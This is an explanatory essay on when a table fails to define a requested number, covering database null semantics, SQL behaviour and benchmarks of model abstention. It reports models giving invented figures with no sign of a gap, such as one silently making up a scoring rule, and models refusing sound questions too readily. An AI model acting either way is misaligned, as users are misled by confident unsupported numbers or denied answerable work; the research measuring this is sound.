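# Invented Numbers and Refusals When a Table Does Not Define the Quantity Asked For

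## When does a table define a number?

Language models are programs trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the material they were given, which researchers call hallucination. One everyday use of these models is table question answering, in which a person supplies a spreadsheet or connects a database, asks a question in ordinary language, and gets back a figure. Some systems have the model read the cells directly, while others have it write a query in SQL, the standard language for relational databases, and run that query on the data.

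When a model misreads a cell or adds wrongly, the table still defines a correct figure, and anyone with a calculator can find it. But sometimes the table does not define one, because a column is missing, a denominator is zero, two records contradict each other, or nobody has chosen the formula. If a model answers "74.2" in such a case, no other number would have been more correct.

### A definition

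Take a table, a question that asks for a number, and the conventions that the table's users have agreed on: what each column counts, whether one row stands for one clinic, how to compute a named measure. The table usually leaves something open. Some cells are blank, or nobody recorded a detail that the question needs. Now imagine every way of filling in what is open that respects both the recorded cells and the conventions, and call each of these a completion. Work out the answer in each completion, and collect the results in a set:

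V = { q(I) : I is a completion that the conventions allow, and the question q has a value in I }

The table defines the quantity only if V holds exactly one number. Otherwise the quantity is undefined, and if V holds two or more numbers, it is also underdetermined. A specific figure given for an undefined quantity is an invented number, even if it later proves correct, because the table provides no reason to prefer it.

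A strict version of the definition also requires the question to have a value in every completion. Suppose a clinic notes that it finished all its referrals but leaves the number of referrals blank. The share finished is 100% in every completion with at least one referral and undefined in the completion with none. V then contains a single number, even though the table does not establish that the share has a value.

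Three clinics will serve as the example.

| Clinic | Visits | Distinct patients | Referrals | Completed referrals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 120 | 80 | 10 | 7 |
| South | 90 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| East | 60 | (blank) | 5 | 4 |

The conventions are that each clinic has one row, the list of clinics is complete, "distinct patients" counts each person once at each clinic they visited, and the completion rate is completed referrals divided by referrals. Total visits are 270 in every completion of the table, because nothing left unspecified affects that column.

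Searching a table for empty cells is a poor test of whether it defines a quantity. A table can define an answer even when a relevant cell is blank. East's number of distinct patients is missing, but its 60 visits cannot have come from more than 60 people, so the number of clinics that saw at least 70 distinct patients is still one. A table can also leave a quantity undefined when no relevant cell is blank. North and South have no blanks, but each clinic counted its own patients and nobody recorded how many people went to both. The number of distinct patients across the two is 80 if all 60 of South's patients also visited North and 140 if none did. Every whole number in between is also possible, so V has 61 members.

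### Types of undefined quantity

| Type | Question | V | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | Average waiting time | Any non-negative number | A record of waiting times |
| Missing value | Distinct patients at East | 1 to 60 | The figure for the blank cell |
| Conflict | Visits at North, if a second row for North gives 130 | Empty | Evidence of which row is right, or a rule of precedence |
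| Broken arithmetic rule | South's completion rate | Empty | No further data; only a reporting rule |
| Underdetermination with every cell filled | Distinct patients across North and South | 80 to 140 | Records of individual patients |
| Unset formula | "Efficiency score" of each clinic | Any number | A decision about the formula |

The types sort undefined quantities by cause, and V records the result. A missing field, a missing value and an unset formula all leave the quantity underdetermined, as does the overlap between North's and South's patients. The overlap has its own row because the table has no visible gap in that case.

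Agreement among users can help much more with some types than with others. An unset formula is entirely a matter of convention. An efficiency score might mean visits per patient, which gives North and South 1.5 each, or completed referrals per hundred visits, which gives North 5.8 and South zero. Collecting more data would not settle which formula to use. Some organisations record such choices in a semantic layer, an authoritative description of which business measures exist in a dataset and how to compute each. The missing formula is easy to overlook when the measure has a familiar name. An "average completion rate" can correctly be given as 73% if all referrals are pooled (11 out of 15), 75% if the two clinics that have a rate are averaged, or 50% if South is entered as zero.

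The two rows for North conflict only because each clinic is supposed to have one row. If each row covered a month, the two would add up to 250 visits without conflict. A rule that the latest entry counts would also leave a single value. A blank can have an agreed meaning if the clinics have documented one, but a bad convention can turn a missing value into a conflict. For example, reading East's blank as zero would contradict its 60 visits.

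The quotient a/b is the number x for which x times b equals a. No x satisfies this for 5/0 and every x satisfies it for 0/0, so ordinary arithmetic leaves division by zero undefined. Designers of formal systems have had to choose how to handle it. *On SMT Theory Design* (Ait El Hara, Bobot and Bury, 2024) compares the choices made for SMT solvers, programs that check whether logical formulas can be true. In the solvers' theories of integers and real numbers, the result of dividing by zero may be any value. In the theory of fixed-size bit-vectors, which models computer hardware, unsigned division by zero returns a string of ones. Floating-point arithmetic has a special value, NaN ("not a number"), for undefined results.

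For South, V contains every number under the unconstrained reading and none under the ordinary reading, so neither defines a rate. Only a stipulated constant does. The clinics could agree to report 100% wherever there were no referrals to complete, and the figure would then be correct under that rule, though it would measure nothing that South did. Ait El Hara and colleagues point out that it is often unclear which constant to choose, especially when a legitimate calculation can produce the same value. A reader who sees 100% for South cannot tell it from the 100% of a clinic that completed fifty out of fifty referrals.

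Agreement among the staff cannot supply missing data, such as how long people waited or how many visited both clinics. The staff can agree to count patients separately at each clinic and add the results, which gives 140, but that answers a different question. A range also answers a different question, but "between 80 and 140" is a correct and useful reply because the smallest and largest members of V are defined quantities.

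### Roots in database theory

Database researchers worked on these problems decades before people asked language models about spreadsheets. E. F. Codd, who proposed the relational model behind SQL databases, represented a missing entry by a special mark, the null. Codd's later paper *Missing information (applicable and inapplicable) in relational databases* (SIGMOD Record, December 1986) divides missing entries into two kinds. A value is missing but applicable if it exists or soon will and someone may enter it later, as when a supplier can deliver a part but the price is not on file. A value is inapplicable if nothing belongs in the column, as with the name of an unmarried employee's spouse. In the terms used here, a question about an applicable missing value leaves V with many members, and a question about an inapplicable one leaves it empty. East's patient count is missing but applicable.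 The date of South's most recent referral would be inapplicable if South had never made one. Codd distinguished both kinds from the result of an impossible calculation, such as an average over no values, where no entry is missing.

A null marks a visible gap in a row. Whole rows can also be missing, and what their absence means is again a convention. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, named the two possible conventions. Under the closed-world assumption, a fact that does not follow from the database counts as false, so if an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, there is no such flight. Under the open-world assumption, the flight may or may not exist. In another of Reiter's examples, there are four teachers, a to d, and the records show only a and b teaching student B. Asked who does not teach B, a closed-world system answers c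 and d, while an open-world system cannot name anyone.

Even the total of 270 visits depends on this choice. If the list of clinics may be incomplete, a fourth clinic could add any number of visits, and the table establishes only that the total is at least 270. The choice between the two assumptions therefore matters greatly for sums and counts. The textbook chapter *Incomplete Information*, by Abiteboul, Hull and Vianu, remarks that the choice generally makes little difference to the results it covers, but those results concern lists of facts that a query retrieves.

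For Reiter, the closed-world assumption requires that the database's owners have no gaps in their knowledge of the domain; anyone unsure whether teacher a taught student C could not use it. A blank cell is an admitted gap, so the assumption does not justify reading it as zero. The assumption can also produce contradictions. Suppose a database contains only the statement that North or South closed on Friday. It does not follow that North closed, so the assumption makes "North closed" false. The same reasoning makes "South closed" false, which contradicts the original statement. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent database whose statements include no such choice between positive facts, and plain tables of facts meet that condition.

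The definition by V comes most directly from work on querying tables with nulls. In *Incomplete Information in Relational Databases*, Imieliński and Lipski (1984) treated such a table as representing a set of complete tables, any of which might be the true one. They required a query system to be safe, meaning that nobody can use it to derive an incorrect conclusion, and complete, meaning that it yields every valid conclusion its operations can express. The valid conclusions are the results that the query returns for every possible table, which later authors call the certain answers. Abiteboul and colleagues call them "sure" facts and pair them with a more general form of V, the set of all possible answers, one for each possible state of the world.

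A question that asks for one number gets at most one number from each possible table. The number is certain if every possible table yields the same one. Unless records conflict, this is the same as requiring that V have exactly one member, together with the condition on completions that yield nothing. When records conflict, no possible table agrees with them, so any statement about all possible tables is true by default. Both 120 and 130 would then count as certain values for North's visits, as would every other number. Requiring V to have exactly one member rules this out, because V is empty in this case.

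Imieliński and Lipski also showed that it matters whether two blanks stand for the same unknown value. In one of their tables, an unnamed teacher has the databases course on Monday and Thursday, and a repeated variable records that it is the same person both days. Similarly, if a quarterly report copies East's blank from the monthly sheet and records that both blanks stand for the same figure, the difference between them is zero, even though nobody knows the figure. Without that record, the difference could be anything from −59 to 59.

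Certain answers work well for lists but badly for arithmetic. *Querying Incomplete Numerical Data* (Console, Libkin and Peterfreund, 2022) gives the example of a sum that includes one null, known only to be an integer. No total is certain and infinitely many are possible, so neither the certain answers nor the possible ones help the user. Many practitioners impute the null, replacing it with a plausible value, perhaps one that resembles the rest of the column, and then query the table as if it were complete. The result is a single number with no sign that anything was missing. The paper proposes attaching a probability distribution to each null instead and reporting how likely the total is to fall within a given interval. Computing these probabilities exactly is intractable in general, but the paper gives an efficient way to approximate them to within a fixed error. The distribution is another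 convention, and it defines the probability rather than the total, but the probability is often more useful to report.

### What SQL returns

SQL does not compute V. It uses one null for every kind of missing entry and handles it by a set of local rules, and the results can look normal. According to the manuals of PostgreSQL and SQLite, two widely used database systems, sum adds up the non-null values. Summing the column of distinct patients over the clinics therefore gives 140. But East had 60 visits and so at least one patient, so the true total is between 141 and 200, and 140 is not a possible answer. The average SQL gives, 70, is also impossible, because the true average over the three clinics is between 47 and 66.7.

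Filtering rows brings a different problem because SQL treats a comparison with a null as unknown, rather than true or false, and a query keeps only the rows for which its condition is true. A query for clinics with either fewer than 70 distinct patients or at least 70 should count all three, but SQL counts two because East's patient count is null and both comparisons are unknown. *A Formalization of SQL with Nulls* (2020) cites earlier work which proved that SQL can err in both directions when a table contains nulls, returning some results that are not certain answers and omitting others that are. That work also proposed modified rules that fix one fault or the other and still run efficiently.

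The conventions are clearest when there is nothing to add up. No clinic made more than 20 referrals, so a query about the visits of clinics with more than 20 referrals selects no rows.

| Calculation | Ordinary mathematics | PostgreSQL | SQLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of no rows | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum over no rows | 0 | Null | Null from sum(), 0.0 from total() |
| Average over no rows | No value | Null | Null |
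| South's rate, 0/0 | No value | Error | Null |

Mathematicians set the empty sum to zero so that the total for two separate groups always equals the sum of their totals, even when one group is empty. The SQL standard requires a null instead. Tom Lane, a PostgreSQL developer, wrote on the project's bug list that he would have chosen zero, but that the project follows the specification when in doubt. SQLite also follows the standard, but its documentation calls the rule a "design problem" and offers total() as a workaround. SQLite computes an average as the total divided by the count. With no rows, this is 0/0, so the average is undefined even if the empty sum is zero.

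The two systems differ more on division by zero. PostgreSQL stops with an error, so the user at least knows that something is wrong, while SQLite returns null and continues. SQLite also returns null for other impossible calculations. On SQLite's user forum, Ho (2022) traced a puzzling result to a column that contained both positive and negative infinity, whose sum is undefined (NaN) in standard floating-point arithmetic. Another contributor explained that SQLite always converts NaN to null.

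A null from SQLite can therefore mean that a number exists but nobody entered it (East's patients), that no number exists (South's rate), or that the number is zero (visits at clinics with more than 20 referrals). The usual remedy replaces all three with zero. According to PostgreSQL's manual, the function coalesce can substitute zero for a null when necessary, and SQLite has the same function. Zero is correct for the visits, which are a sum over no rows. In the other two cases, the substitution would show East with 60 visits and no patients, and South with a completion rate of 0% although it had no referrals to complete.

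## How does recognising an undefined quantity differ from abstaining?

Recognising that a table does not define a quantity is a judgement, which can be right or wrong, whereas abstaining is the behaviour of giving no answer, for whatever reason. A language model that gives no number can leave the user unsure whether the table defines the quantity, just as a null from SQLite does.

A model can recognise that a quantity is undefined and still give a number, or abstain for the wrong reason. If asked how many distinct patients North and South had between them, it might reply, "The table does not record how many people went to both clinics, so the total is 140." The model has correctly recognised the gap but still invented a number. If asked for South's completion rate, it might reply that South's referral data are missing. That reply contains no number, but the reason is false because the table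 records zero referrals, and someone may go looking for a file that does not exist. A grounded refusal gives no number and correctly explains what the table lacks or why no value exists.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured how often models recognise that a question lacks necessary information but answer it anyway. They gave such questions in mathematics, science, history and medicine to two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They counted a question as answerable only if the context supported exactly one answer, which is close to the definition used here. Another language model then read the intermediate steps and judged whether the tested model had recognised that information was missing. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model recognised this in 52.9% of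 cases and abstained in 21.1%, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 recognised it in 45.3% and abstained in 18.6%. In about 60% of the cases where a model recognised that information was missing, it answered anyway. Both models are small and well behind the best of late 2026, so the rates may not carry over to stronger models. The abstention rates alone would not have shown how often the models recognised the missing information.

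The opposite mismatch, declining for the wrong reason, appears in text-to-SQL, the translation of plain-language questions into database queries. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as ambiguous if two or more non-equivalent queries would answer it correctly and unanswerable if none would, then divides both groups by cause. On one of its two datasets, the best of eight open models placed 70.5% of questions in the right broad group (answerable, ambiguous or unanswerable) but named the exact category for only 59.1%. The models' explanations of why a question had no answer were accurate 67.5% of the time on average, and telling the models the correct category raised this to 87.6%. They had most trouble with missing relationships. For example, a university database might list teachers and courses without linking them, so no query can find who teaches a given course.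 The overlap between North's and South's patients is a gap of this kind, since every column is present and only the connection is missing.

### Abstaining through uncertainty

Much of the research on abstention starts from another situation, in which a question has a right answer and the model may not know it. The model estimates the probability p that its answer is right and answers only if p exceeds some threshold t. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes writing the threshold into a test's instructions. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The expected score from answering is then

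p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6. The rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure.

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, apply the same idea to incomplete evidence. In one example, a patient has been tired for two months and seems to lack iron, but blood tests would reveal coeliac disease. The patient has the disease whether or not anyone orders the tests, so a model's confidence in a diagnosis concerns a definite fact. The researchers had a model answer each question repeatedly from different subsets of the evidence and counted how often it reached the known correct answer. They then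 trained it to predict this success rate before answering, which reduced the error of its confidence estimates, measured by the Brier score, by up to 60%.

Under this approach, evidence is sufficient when the model is likely to reach the right answer from it, even if the evidence is incomplete and the model relies partly on background knowledge. That suits diagnosis better than tables. The table allows East any number of patients from 1 to 60. North and South both average 1.5 visits per patient, and the same ratio would give East 40. If East's own records showed 40, a grader would mark the guess correct, and a model that often guessed well in this way would learn to answer with confidence.

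East has a true patient count, but South has no true completion rate, so any number given for that rate has zero probability of being right. Similarly, an efficiency score has no true value until somebody chooses a formula. A perfectly calibrated model would rightly abstain in both cases, but its low confidence in every number would look the same as ordinary ignorance. Anyone who can read South's row and knows how division works can be certain that South has no rate, so "I'm not sure" would misdescribe what the model can know. The scoring rule gives "I don't know" zero points, but a statement that South has no completion rate is a correct answer and should earn the full point.

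Treating "no such value" as one more possible answer, with its own probability, is a fair way to defend thresholds. However, that probability concerns the table and the conventions, and measuring how firmly the model holds to a particular number does not provide it. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested 16 ways of scoring a model's uncertainty on general-knowledge questions, using five models. For each clear question with a single answer, they wrote a version with key details removed, so that nobody could answer it without clarification. They measured how well each score picked out the responses to discard, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. All 16 methods did worse when the vague versions were mixed in, and the best result fell from 0.64 to 0.45. The models tended to settle on one reading of a vague question and answer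 it confidently, so a threshold would have let those answers through.

### What different replies tell the user

The clinic table shows how much replies can differ when none of them gives the single number requested.

| Question | Reply | What the user learns | Grounded refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average waiting time | "I don't know." | Nothing about the table | No |
| Average waiting time | "The table has no waiting times." | What data to look for | Yes |
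| Average waiting time | "I can't share information about patients." | That the model treats the subject as off limits | No, a safety refusal |
| Distinct patients across North and South | "Between 80 and 140." | What the table does establish | No, an answer to a related question |
| Efficiency score | "The table comes with no formula for this. Which one do you use?" | What decision to make | Yes, with a request |

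One way to tell the three replies about waiting times apart is to add a column of waiting times to the table and ask again. A model that replied "The table has no waiting times" should now give a number. A model that gave a safety refusal, which developers train into models for harmful requests, would probably still refuse, because that refusal depends on the subject of the question and not on the contents of the table. A model that replied "I don't know" may or may not answer. It may have been reacting to the missing column, or it may be unable to average a column reliably, in which case the new data would not help.

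### How answerability research drew the lines

Early tests of answerability did not need to distinguish between the reasons a question could not be answered. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions to an existing reading test. Crowdworkers wrote each one about a paragraph that did not answer it but contained a plausible wrong answer. One question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which the paragraph also mentions. The treaty presumably has a name, so "unanswerable" here means that the paragraph does not supply the answer. The closest equivalent in the clinic table is a missing waiting-time column.

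The systems of the time estimated the probability that a question was unanswerable and abstained above a threshold, which the researchers tuned separately for each system. Abstaining on an unanswerable question earned full marks with no reason required, even though the questions had quite different faults. In a sample of 100, some swapped one name or date for another, some reversed the meaning of a sentence, some asked about things the paragraph never settled, and seven were in fact answerable. A system that abstained on everything scored 48.9 out of 100, against 66.3 for the best system and 89.5 for people. When systems gave wrong answers to unanswerable questions, about half of those answers exactly matched the planted answers.

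*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later survey, defines abstention as refusal to answer and separates the reasons for it into three perspectives: the query, the model's knowledge and human values. Each has a score from 0 to 1. The first, a(x), measures how far the query x can be answered. The second, c(x, y), measures the model's confidence in a particular response y. The third, h, measures whether the query and the response are acceptable. In the clinic example, a request for waiting times would score low on a, a sum over thousands of rows that the model must add unaided might score low on c, and a request to identify a patient would score low on h. The survey notes that answerability is difficult to model as confidence. The notation shows one reason, since c needs a response to evaluate and a depends only on the query. However, the framework then combines the scores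 into a single degree of refusal, with full abstention if any of them is zero. This step loses the reason for abstaining unless the system reports it separately.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, and excludes refusals on safety grounds. It distinguishes context that lacks a necessary detail from a question whose intent is unclear. It counts as abstention any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that asks for clarification, answers only part of the question or adds caveats. A language model judges whether each response abstains, answering only yes or no, and it agreed with human annotators in 88% of cases.

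This is a reasonable way to measure overconfidence in conversation, but it is too loose for counting invented numbers. The judge's instructions for underspecified questions describe a failure to abstain as a single answer with no disclaimer, so an answer such as "140, though some people may have visited both clinics" could pass as an abstention. For questions whose answers go out of date, the instructions explicitly accept an approximate answer with a disclaimer. Because the verdict is yes or no, "I don't know" also gets the same credit as a precise account of the missing data.

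### Ambiguous questions and undefined quantities

A question is ambiguous when its wording allows more than one reading. *The Problem of Ambiguity in Table Question Answering* (Osés Grijalba, Ureña-López and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small table with two people called John, one with four points and the other with one. The table holds both possible answers to "How many points does John have?", so the person asking can resolve the ambiguity by saying which John they meant. By contrast, the clinic table could not answer a question about waiting times however the question was worded.

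An ambiguous question leaves a quantity undefined only when its readings give different numbers and no convention determines which one to use. The average completion rate, for example, could be 73%, 75% or 50%. But "How many of the clinics are large?" has the answer one whether "large" means more than 100 visits or at least 70 distinct patients. A quantity can also be undefined when the question is clear, as with the number of distinct people who visited North or South, which has 61 possible values.

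Some of the six types of ambiguity in the study by Osés Grijalba and colleagues are gaps in the data. One example question is how many people earn more than 3,000 US dollars a month, but the salary column gives neither a currency nor a pay period. The question is clear, but only someone who knows what the column records can answer it. The study leaves questions about non-existent data to future work, so its results do not show how models handle a missing column.

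The results again show a model recognising ambiguity more often than it mentions it when answering. When given 300 ambiguous questions to answer, the best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, flagged the problem in 52 (17%). When asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, it caught 72% of the ambiguous ones, although more than a third of its warnings concerned clear questions. The prompt for the first test may account for part of the difference, because it required an answer field and a short explanation and told the model to write no more than necessary.

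The distinction matters in practice because it helps determine whom to ask. Sullutrone and colleagues treat "the students in my department" as ambiguous because the user can name the department, and they want the system to ask. In their scheme, a request for letter grades is unanswerable if the database holds only numerical grades and no rule for converting them, and the system should explain what is missing. They classify requests by the number of valid queries, not the number of possible values. Average waiting time could be any non-negative number, but it has no valid query. An efficiency score would be ambiguous if the clinics had two formulas on file and unanswerable if they had none.

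### When an estimate serves the user

Even a well-grounded refusal may not help someone who needs a figure. Gomm, Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *Are We Asking the Right Questions?*, make a strong case against refusing whenever a query leaves something unspecified. Someone who asks for the average summer temperature in Copenhagen has not said which years to include or which months count as summer, and expects the system to choose sensibly. The researchers call such a query cooperative because it gives enough information, directly or by reasonable inference, to identify at least one valid interpretation. "What is the average temperature?" is not cooperative because it names no place. In the 15 datasets they examined, only a small fraction of queries had a single interpretation, so a system that declined all the rest would decline most of the time. They recommend that systems make reasonable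 choices and disclose them, so that users can correct those choices.

Models can also decline too readily. Gu and colleagues trained two models to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. The models then abstained far more often when information was missing, but the share of well-defined questions they answered fell from 100% to 92.4% for one and 94.7% for the other.

The argument from cooperation applies to choices about what the question means. If a user asks for the average completion rate, "75%, averaging the two clinics that had referrals" is a good answer because the user can see the choice and ask for another. The argument does not apply to missing facts, such as how many people visited both clinics. When a fact is missing, a range is often the better reply. If the clinics want to write to everyone who visited North or South and have 150 envelopes, they can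 see from "between 80 and 140" that they have enough. If they have 100, they can see that they need to compare the patient lists to find out.

A labelled estimate can help when a true value exists and the table contains evidence about it. For East, a model could reply, "The patient count is missing. If East's patients visit as often as those at the other clinics, it is about 40, but the table allows anything from 1 to 60." The user can check the calculation and reject the assumption, perhaps because East runs a weekly clinic for people with chronic conditions. The figure of 40 is what the count would be under that assumption, and the table does define that.

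"About 25 minutes (estimated)" also carries a label, but the table has no data that bears on waiting times, so the user cannot reconstruct the figure. The word "estimated" wrongly suggests that the model calculated it. If the number came from published data on similar clinics, the reply should name the data and present the number as a fact about those clinics. South has no completion rate to estimate because it made no referrals. A model could offer the 73% rate at the other two clinics as a forecast of what South might achieve if it began making referrals, and warn that it is based on 15 cases, but a forecast does not belong in a column of past results.

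Even a good label helps only the people who see it. Wen and colleagues class replies of the form "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention, and in a conversation the reader sees both the refusal and the guess. But if someone copies the 40 into East's blank cell in a spreadsheet and leaves out the sentence about visiting habits, the next person to add up the column will get 180 patients, with no sign that 40 of them came from an assumption.

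## How often do models return a number when spreadsheet data cannot support one?

Most current models answer a question even when the spreadsheet lacks something the answer depends on. *TrustDABench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 1,205 questions about data files that the researchers had altered to make the questions unanswerable. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, refused outright about one time in six. How often models refuse depends heavily on what is wrong with the data and on whether they have been told that something might be wrong.

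### How the researchers broke the spreadsheets

They started from questions with known answers in two existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), one mostly about Excel workbooks and the other about CSV files, which store tables as plain text. They treat an analysis as a chain of K steps, such as finding a column, filtering the rows and dividing one total by another. For step k, F_k is 1 if the data for that step are accurate, sufficient and consistent, and 0 otherwise. R_k is 1 if the model can carry out the step correctly from those data. A supported answer is within reach only if

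F₁R₁ × F₂R₂ × … × F_K R_K = 1

so a single zero puts it out of reach. To make a question unanswerable, the researchers turned F to zero at a necessary step.

The definition by V considers which answers the data allow, whereas this one considers a particular way of calculating the answer. Even if that calculation is impossible, another may give the same figure. For instance, someone who deletes a total may leave behind the parts that add up to it. The researchers therefore rejected any item whose remaining files offered a reliable way to recover the answer.

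They used seven kinds of defect. The last column of the table covers only the workbook questions, combines all eight models, and is derived from the paper's breakdown of 3,695 failures by defect.

| Defect | Questions | Trials with no valid refusal |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary column is absent | 396 | 72% |
| Necessary values are blank | 282 | 78% |
| Two columns with different meanings share a header | 208 | 98% |
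| Two records give different values for one fact | 148 | 99% |
| Data for a later step are absent | 121 | 79% |
| One of several files is absent | 32 | 65% |
| Labels that locate the data, such as sheet names, are absent | 18 | 95% |

Language models made the edits and ran a first check. Ten experts then each reviewed a share of the candidates, and an item was kept only if at least 90% of the votes on it were "valid". About 86% of the candidates passed. The experts saw the record of each edit, so their votes confirm that the defects are real but do not measure how often a person would spot one unaided.

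The tested models worked as agents that could take many steps on their own by writing and running Python code and shell commands. Another language model then compared each final answer with the recorded reason why the question had no answer. To earn 1 point for a full refusal, a model had to decline or ask for clarification, give the right reason and offer no concrete result, which is close to a grounded refusal. A partial refusal, which recognised the problem but still gave a speculative or substitute answer, earned 0.5. Everything else earned 0. The results below are averages over the two benchmarks, in per cent.

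| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal | No valid refusal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.5 | 15.4 | 68.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 11.5 | 6.9 | 81.7 | 14.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 81.7 | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2 | 7.9 | 83.9 | 12.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 86.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.2 | 2.6 | 91.2 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.6 | 4.7 | 90.7 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 3.7 | 4.6 | 91.6 | 6.0 |

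These scores are not a direct count of invented numbers. Zeros also include refusals that give the wrong reason and runs that end with no usable answer. For the workbook questions, Shi and colleagues found that 74.8% of the failures, or about 61% of all trials, were unsupported answers with no hint of a problem. Counting only zeros can also miss invented numbers, because a reply that mentions the gap but still gives an invented number can earn a half point.

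The paper does not say outright whether the models' instructions warned them about defective data. It reports that mentioning possible defects in the prompt raises scores significantly, especially for stronger models, though they remain low. The results in the table therefore most likely describe models that had no warning. Stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra, have appeared since.

### Why conflicts are harder to notice than gaps

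Across all models, the average score was 16.49% when information was missing and 0.46% when it conflicted. No model scored above 1.54% on the two kinds of conflict combined.

A likely reason is that conflicting records do not stop the calculation. Code that refers to a missing column fails with an error, which the model has to handle, but code that sums a column in which one product appears twice runs normally. In one of the study's worked cases, a ledger of range hoods listed 43 units of one product, and the researchers appended a second record with the same product and barcode range but 25 units. The ledger's total is 1,151 if the first record is right and 1,133 if the second is. Claude Sonnet 5 summed the column and reported 1,176, which is wrong in both cases.

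The figures for blank values also fit this explanation. The models refused slightly less often when values were blank than when a column was missing. Common data-analysis software skips blanks when averaging, as SQL does, so blanks are less likely to cause errors in the code.

Obstruction cannot fully explain this, because models sometimes find a conflict and answer anyway. GPT-5.5 had to report the average performance score of 619 workers from a sheet with two columns headed "Total Score". It compared the columns and found that they differed in 399 rows. It then used the one that its software had left as "Total Score" rather than the one that the software had renamed "Total Score.1" to keep the two apart. The suffix was no evidence about which column held the real totals.

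When a column is missing, the table often contains a possible substitute. In another version of the same workbook, the researchers deleted the total score and left four component scores. A Gemini model averaged the four, on the grounds that they used the same scale as the total, and reported that 16% of the workers were high performers. Based on the original column, the share was at least 58%. Nothing in the reply indicated that the model had made up the scoring rule.

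Some of the other cases are more open to dispute. One question asked for the average number and value of transactions among suppliers with transaction data. The researchers blanked the value for one of 21 suppliers, and a Gemini model averaged the remaining 20. Shi and colleagues count this as a failure because the average over all 21 is unknown. But many analysts would routinely leave out the incomplete record. The average over the 20 suppliers with a recorded value would correctly answer a slightly different question, and the model's mistake was not saying that it had left one supplier out.

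The test also does not show how often GPT-5.5's caution leads it to refuse answerable questions. Shi and colleagues gave the models a second set of files, rearranged without changing the answers. GPT-5.5 failed on 13.2% of the rearranged versions of questions it had originally answered correctly, compared with 9.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, but this measure counts both wrong numbers and needless refusals as failures.

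### What a warning changes

Tian, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *TabularGSM*, found that older models showed a similar gap between missing and contradictory data, even though the instructions warned them to expect both. The researchers built their tables from school word problems, such as one in which Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she eats three and bakes with four, and she sells the rest for $2 each. A language model translated each problem into formal constraints, and an SMT solver worked out the answer and compared it with the known one. The language model then moved the numbers into a table row and replaced them with letters in the question, and the solver checked the result again. The tables also contained rows about other people, which made the right row harder to find.

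The researchers set missing-data traps by blanking out a number that the problem needed. They set contradictory ones by adding a column that gave a different value for a quantity the other cells already determined. For example, Janet's row might list 12 eggs for sale when the other cells imply nine. Her income would then be $24 using the listed count and $18 using the implied one.

Half of the test questions were sound, and each of the two kinds of trap made up a quarter. The models were told that some problems might have no solution and that they should answer "Unsolvable" in those cases. The table shows results in per cent for four of the 18 models and, for comparison, a hypothetical system that rejects every question.

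| Model | Sound questions answered correctly | Missing-data traps rejected | Contradictory traps rejected | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.6 | 85.2 | 68.4 | 72.7 |
| GPT-4 | 66.4 | 74.0 | 22.5 | 57.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.4 | 22.4 | 6.4 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 2.2 | 91.2 | 84.0 | 44.9 |
| Always "Unsolvable" | 0 | 100 | 100 | 50.0 |

Qwen2.5 3B rejected nearly all the traps, but it also rejected almost everything else. It answered only 2% of the sound questions correctly, compared with 23% of similar questions in a test without traps or a warning. It still scored higher overall than the much more capable 14-billion-parameter version, and a system that never answered anything would have scored higher than both. A model's rejection rate on traps therefore means little without its results on sound questions.

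The warning matters because it tells the model to look for a fault and gives it an acceptable way to report one. A user who has overlooked a blank cell gives no such warning, so the same models would probably catch fewer traps in ordinary use. The warning can also reduce accuracy on sound questions. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on these fell from 87% to 68% in the mixed test, and some of that loss may be false refusals. Tian and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra step of deciding whether each problem has a solution.

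Qwen3 8B was also tested on traps that a person would find easier to see. It detected the problem 92% of the time when the table had no row for the person in the question, compared with 70% when only a necessary value was blank. But when two columns had the same header and different values, it detected the problem 36% of the time, compared with 38% for subtler contradictions. Making contradictions more visible may not have helped because even an obvious one often does not stop the model from calculating an answer.

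These results are from 2025 and earlier, and much stronger models have since replaced all 18. The results are also hard to compare with the 2026 figures. The tables with traps had about 90 cells, while the broken files in the test by Shi and colleagues averaged well over a thousand rows, and the models in that test could run code. So GPT-4's 22% on contradictions does not show that it was better at finding them than GPT-5.5.

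### When the attachment is missing altogether

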